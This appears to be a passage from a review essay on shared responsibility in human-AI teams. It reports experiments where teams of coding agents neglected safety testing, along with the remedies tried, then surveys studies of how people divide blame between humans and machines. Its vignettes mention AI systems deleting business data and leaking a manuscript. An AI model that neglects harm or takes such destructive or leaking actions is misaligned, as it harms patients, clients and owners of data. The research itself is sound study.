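| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% | 4.3 |

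On the sepsis task, testing, finding harm and trying to fix the program together account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. Attempts to fix the program account for most of that. After adjusting for testing and finding harm, the single agent is still 16.8 points ahead, and its lead falls to 3.9 points after also adjusting for attempts to fix the program.

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the 84 per cent does not prove causation. They assigned the arrangements at random but did not control the agents' behaviour, so something else could have led to both more testing and better programs. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

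Diffusion of responsibility explains much less on the news task, where the same behaviours account for only 16 per cent of the single agent's advantage, and that could be due to chance. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7 per cent of news runs, compared with 27 per cent on the sepsis task. The behaviours consistently explained part of the single agent's advantage only with Opus 4.7.

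### Which remedies worked

The manager created a safety lead by making one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program and giving it authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this raised the Mythos team's score by 79 points, which put it above the ordinary single agent. It also closed the gap between the team and the single agent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But it recovered only 23 of the 36 points that the Opus 4.7 team had lost, and it had no effect on the Opus 4.1 team's score. On the news task, a lead alone made almost no difference on average.

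In the safety document, the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The document did not make agents test more or find more harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, which would explain why it works well with a lead. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy. It brought teams up to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and to within a few points of that level on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. In a further test with business proposals, an ethics lead with authority over the team brought Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score, and adding a document helped further.

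Other remedies were much less dependable. Group chat helped the Mythos team a lot on the sepsis task but did little or nothing for three of the other models. Requiring coders to report concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them submit their work to a reviewer, even one instructed to look for safety problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues also told *every* coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, in any part of the program. This did not close the gap either, which suggests that leaving safety out of the coders' instructions was not the only reason the ordinary team failed. The instruction worked less well than giving the responsibility to one agent, as the bystander experiments would lead us to expect.

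Another possible explanation is that the safety lead's specific task made the difference, not the responsibility that came with it. Researchers could test this by telling a single coder to run the finished program on real patient records and correct any errors, without mentioning responsibility.

A higher safety score is also not always better. A program that treated all 100 patients would get a perfect score but use four times the budget. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore tried to match the choices of a single agent, with or without a safety reminder, rather than maximize the score. The combined remedy was near the cautious end of that range, which a hospital with few intensive-care beds might not want.

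### How far the human comparison goes

The agents' behaviour resembles that of Moriarty's beachgoers, because having a job seems to have affected both whether they noticed a problem and whether they acted on it. It fits less well with the experiment on group leaders, because the AI teams already had a manager, whose general authority did not prevent the failures. The manager could not edit files, which may partly explain this, but it could have told a coder to test the program.

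The causes may also differ. Darley and Latané's students wanted to help but were afraid of looking foolish, whereas the coding agents may just have been sticking to their assignments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that some classic psychological effects appear in AI agents only when the prompt names the experiment, and that one never appeared. The paper lists the bystander experiment among the tests still to be run.

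### What an assigned role shows

Companies that use teams of agents should make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, give it the power to change things, write down what "safe" means, and test the team as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, so a company that uses another developer's models can't assume the same remedy will work. And since a lead alone did so little on the news task, appointing one doesn't by itself show that a company took reasonable care.

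The experiments show only that assigning a role changed what agents did, not that the safety lead took its duty seriously. Lowering the threshold on the ward's monitor would also change what it did, but that would be no reason to think the monitor owed the patients more.

Someone who believes that a role can give a machine obligations could reply that a safety lead does much more than a threshold. It can look for faults that nobody has described to it and repair them in other agents' work, which is close to what Collins means by working out the demands of a role from its purpose. This ability makes such an agent a better candidate for having duties than a monitor is. But the scores would be the same whether the agent understood why a missed case of sepsis matters or had only learned what human safety leads usually do.

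## How people divide blame between human and machine

After a human-machine team fails, relatives, colleagues and jurors will blame someone, even without a theory of responsibility. Psychologists study how people assign blame mostly by asking them to read short fictional stories and rate everyone involved. The results often seem to contradict each other, partly because the ratings measure different things.

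### Two drivers who both fail to swerve

In the back-up version of the ward case, the monitor sends no page and the nurse skips her round. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested a close equivalent on the road. They asked 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a secondary driver, whose job is to step in when the main driver makes a mistake. The main driver stays in a lane where a pedestrian is walking, the secondary driver does not swerve, and the car kills the pedestrian. Awad and colleagues call this a "missed intervention".

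Each participant read about one of four cars and rated, on 100-point scales, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. Answers to the two questions did not differ significantly, so the researchers pooled them:

| Main driver | Secondary driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of secondary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
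| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

A machine that was driving received a rating of 57 when its partner was human and 68 when its partner was another machine. A machine in the secondary role was rated 53 with a human partner and 69 with a machine partner. The machine behaved the same way in each comparison, and only its partner changed.

The table shows little sign that people blame the human more when they blame the machine less. Humans got between 73 and 78 whoever their partner was. Participants rated each driver separately, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, and most of the reduction in the machine's blame was not added to the human's.

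The effect seems to require two failures. In a second story, the main driver correctly stays in its lane and the secondary driver swerves into a pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who swerved a score between 81 and 87, whether it was a human or a machine. This story also replaces an omission with an action, which could explain the result. But Awad and colleagues ran another experiment, with 779 people, that included cars with only one driver. When a lone driver failed to swerve, humans and machines both scored 76. People will therefore blame a machine heavily for failing to act if no human shared the job.

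Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference. Perhaps people see the machine as a stand-in for its manufacturer, and think a manufacturer is less responsible when someone else also made a mistake. That would be reasonable if they treated humans the same way, but they didn't. Sharing the car with a human lowered a machine's rating from 76 to 60 or 49, depending on its role, while sharing it with a machine lowered a human's rating only from 76 to 73 or 70.

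Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate. They note that press coverage of the 2016 Tesla crash focused on the driver and included an unfounded rumour that he had been watching a film. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* was not lenient, but it had heard evidence about Tesla's design choices, which the short stories used in experiments leave out.

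### A bank employee paired with an AI system

Sharing work with a machine also affects how people judge themselves. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not say which member was at fault. In some versions the participant was a member of the team, and in others they judged someone else.

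Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to divide responsibility between the two team members. They gave a human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI system than when the partner was another human. This happened even when the mistake was only a filing error that made colleagues work overtime.

On a slider like this, every point that people take away from the AI goes to the human. The studies therefore cannot show whether people were harsher on the human or easier on the machine, though the car experiments suggest they were easier on the machine. Even with the increase, people didn't always take most of the responsibility. In the first study, participants gave themselves 41 points when they imagined working with a colleague and 48 with an AI system, still slightly less than half.

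Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to decide what to do. Participants in the second study also rated the autonomy of both team members, and these ratings accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. More than half of the effect therefore has some other explanation. A later study tested whether people divided responsibility differently when they saw more mind in the partner, such as an ability to plan or to tell right from wrong, and found no measurable difference.

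According to Nyilasy and colleagues, the rational answer was to split the blame evenly, because the story gave no reason to single anyone out. That seems too strong, because a loan officer can usually question a recommendation or refuse to sign it, and someone who knows this has a reason to expect more of her. But people may also assume this freedom where it didn't exist, and blame a supervisor who never had a realistic chance to step in, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

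### The Path Model of Blame

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed an account of how people decide whom to blame, called the Path Model of Blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, set out its steps. Someone who notices that an event has violated a norm asks:

1. Did this party cause the event? If not, it gets little or no blame.
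2. Did it act intentionally? If so, the blame depends on its reasons.
3. If it did not act intentionally, should it have prevented the event?
4. Could it have prevented the event?

The answers to the last two questions, about obligation and capacity, determine how much blame people assign for unintended harm. These questions overlap heavily with the steps for finding fault by role, since a role is one of the main sources of obligation. In the ward's threshold variant, the nurse had an obligation to the patient but could not have known he was in danger, so the model predicts little blame for her. The engineers who chose the threshold had both the obligation and the capacity, so it predicts more for them. The prediction for the monitor depends on whether people think a monitor can have an obligation.

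In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in cases about harm involving generative AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about cause, obligation and capacity for the victim, the AI system's user and the company that deployed it, and divided the legal fault among the three in percentages. When two parties had both caused the harm unintentionally, the one with more of the other two factors, obligation and capacity, got at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Shuffling the percentages at random would have produced 58 per cent.

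The model was much worse at predicting amounts. Two parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent by chance. A hospital could use the model to predict which of two people is likely to get more blame, but not how much more.

### Where the AI's share of fault goes

At first, the mock jurors could also assign fault to the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36 per cent did so in at least one of their two cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored advice to make backups. In another, an AI system leaked an author's unpublished manuscript that an editor had given it.

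Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had started with the same percentages in the manuscript case did quite different things:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
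| Second juror, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, as a court might if it treated the AI like an employee. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the deployer's share and gave 15 more points to the author whose manuscript had leaked.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the user or the victim. If the deployer should have received all of that share, leakage occurred in 73 per cent of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI. If proportional increases like the second juror's do not count, the figure is 27 per cent. The lower figure is better evidence that people single out users and victims for blame. But a victim whose share rises can lose compensation whatever the juror's reasoning, and the victim received some of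 the AI's share in 40 of the 97 sets.

The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing anything new about AI, so some of the changes, especially drastic ones like the third juror's, may have come from jurors reconsidering the case. In the ward case, the nurse is the monitor's user, so a jury that wanted to blame the monitor could blame her more instead. The hospital could reduce this risk by showing the jury exactly what she could have known that night.

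In a final round, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect compensation. Under some rules, a small increase in the victim's share of fault can cross a threshold that bars all compensation. Few jurors changed their findings enough to cross such a threshold, and those who did rarely mentioned the money. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50 per cent, which would have barred compensation, to 49 and gave practically the same reasons as before.

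### People who refuse to blame a machine

An average blame rating for a machine can hide a basic disagreement. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. One of the scenarios closely resembles the ward case. A woman goes to a hospital with nausea and discomfort in her left arm. An AI system classifies her as non-critical, and she waits for eight hours. In one version, a doctor then examines her and prescribes medication. In the other, she has a heart attack and dies.

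In the first study to use this story, with 406 participants, people blamed the hospital much more if the patient died. The outcome had only a small effect on how much they blamed the AI system and its developer. Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how far each party had been obliged to ensure the decision was correct. The hospital got 4.7, the developer 4.4 and the AI system 3.3.

How much people blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. People who thought it did blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans, and the rest did not blame it. The average blame assigned to the AI therefore depends heavily on how many participants are in each group and on how researchers handle the answers of those who refuse to blame it.

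*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) compares how much people blame human and robot advisers for recommending action or inaction. In the study's story, a runaway train will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do. When the assistant advised against diverting the train, participants gave the robot 5.3 out of 10 for blame and the human 3.4. When the assistant advised diverting it, the difference was smaller and the evidence for it was inconclusive.

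Starr and colleagues excluded the 38.9 per cent of people in the robot group who rejected the idea of blaming a robot. This was reasonable, because they wanted to compare the standards people apply once they accept a robot as a target of blame. But if those people had been included, split evenly between the two kinds of advice, and had all given the robot a blame rating of zero, the robot's average for advising inaction would have been about 2.7, lower than the human's.

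The robot also differed from a silent monitor because it considered both options and recommended leaving the train alone. Under the Path Model, its advice would count as intentional, and blame would depend mainly on its reasons. Earlier experiments of this type also found more blame for robots that chose inaction in a dilemma. These experiments provide little evidence about how people blame a machine that misses something by accident.

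### More conflicting results

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. The car was driving itself, so no human partner could draw attention away from it. That explains why the result differs from those of the shared-control experiments, but not why it differs from the equal ratings that Awad and colleagues found for lone drivers. The two studies used different stories, and it is not clear which difference between them mattered.

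*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports the opposite result with a single actor. Stuart and Kneer told 513 people about a farm manager who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. The manager was a human, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. People blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two, although they judged its action about equally wrong. They also blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real harm makes people look for a human who is responsible. If they are right, experiments with minor or imaginary consequences may overestimate how much people will blame a machine after a death.

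The wording of the question can matter as much as the story. In their 2021 paper, Lima and colleagues separated eight senses of "responsible" in two experiments, each with about 200 people. Participants considered real defendants from Florida who were seeking release on bail. Either an AI program or a human judge gave advice about each case in the first experiment, and made the decision in the second. The results fell into three groups:

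- **Task, authority, skill and obligation.** People attributed more of all four to the human than to the AI.
- **Cause, blame and liability.** The human and the AI got similar ratings. (People also rated praise, and human decision-makers got more of it than AI ones.)
- **Answerability.** This got the highest ratings of all. People thought an AI that made decisions should justify them as much as a human should, and expected only slightly less of an AI adviser.

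The first group is close to Hart's role responsibility. This may help explain the results of the bank studies, whose first slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible". Some participants could have taken "I am responsible" to mean "it was my job", which people say more readily of a human than of an AI system.

The bail results, however, fit the Path Model poorly. If people thought the AI had less of an obligation and less skill, they should have blamed it less for an unintended mistake. Lima and colleagues reply that people saw the human and the AI as equally strong causes, and that cause comes first in the model. Blame ratings for both were also among the lowest in the study, which may have left little room for a difference.

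### When the machine noticed and the human did not

People can also judge a human's omission differently when a machine succeeds where the human failed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions, an AI system had also examined the images.

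Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults whether the radiologist was legally liable. When the AI had found the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent said yes, compared with 50.0 per cent when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 per cent. Unlike the car experiments, this one varied how well the machine performed and did not measure how much blame participants thought the machine deserved.

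This pattern is at least partly reasonable. The AI's finding the bleed is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have found it too, and according to the Path Model, people consider capacity when they assign blame. The jurors also took the AI's reliability into account. When they learned that half of its alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 per cent. A hospital that measures its AI's false alarms therefore gives its staff a better defence.

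Blame also depends on the radiologist's procedure. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports a follow-up in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist again missed it. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, 75 per cent of mock jurors found fault, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked twice. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second look would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality, which is the case closest to the silent monitor.

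### What blame ratings can and cannot settle

These experiments help predict how people will assign blame. If a hospital monitor and a nurse both fail, people will probably blame the monitor less than they would if no human had been involved. If the law prevents a jury from blaming the monitor, some jurors may shift its share of the blame to the nurse. These predictions are rough because most participants were Americans who answered online, alone and without hearing both sides argue. They may also become outdated quickly. Awad and colleagues collected their main data in 2017, and Michael Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's perceptions of AI are changing along with the technology.

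The ratings cannot show who deserves the blame. Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be wrong to blame machines, but add that if the practice became widespread, it would eventually matter morally and legally. Such a practice might well change the law and still be unfair. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that blame often follows power and social expectations, so people with little standing get more than they should. A night nurse has much less power than a manufacturer, and if most of a jury blamed her, that would not show that she could have saved the patient.

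The ratings also do not show that people think a machine has duties. One mock juror gave an AI system 65 per cent of the fault because it had deleted data "without checking with anyone first", which sounds like a criticism of a careless colleague. Another gave an AI system 20 per cent but explained that it was up to the deployer to teach the system to keep information confidential. The first juror's answer could be cited to support the view that components can have obligations, but the second juror was mainly criticising the company.

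The experiments can still reveal inconsistencies that an investigator should try to avoid. For example, sharing the job reduced people's blame for the machine far more than their blame for the human, which is hard to justify. An investigator on the ward could imagine that a person had been watching the patient instead of the monitor and had failed to call the nurse, and then ask whether the nurse would seem less at fault. If so, the investigator should look for a relevant difference, such as a warning to the nurse that the monitor was unreliable. Without one, the investigator is probably blaming her because there is no other person to blame.
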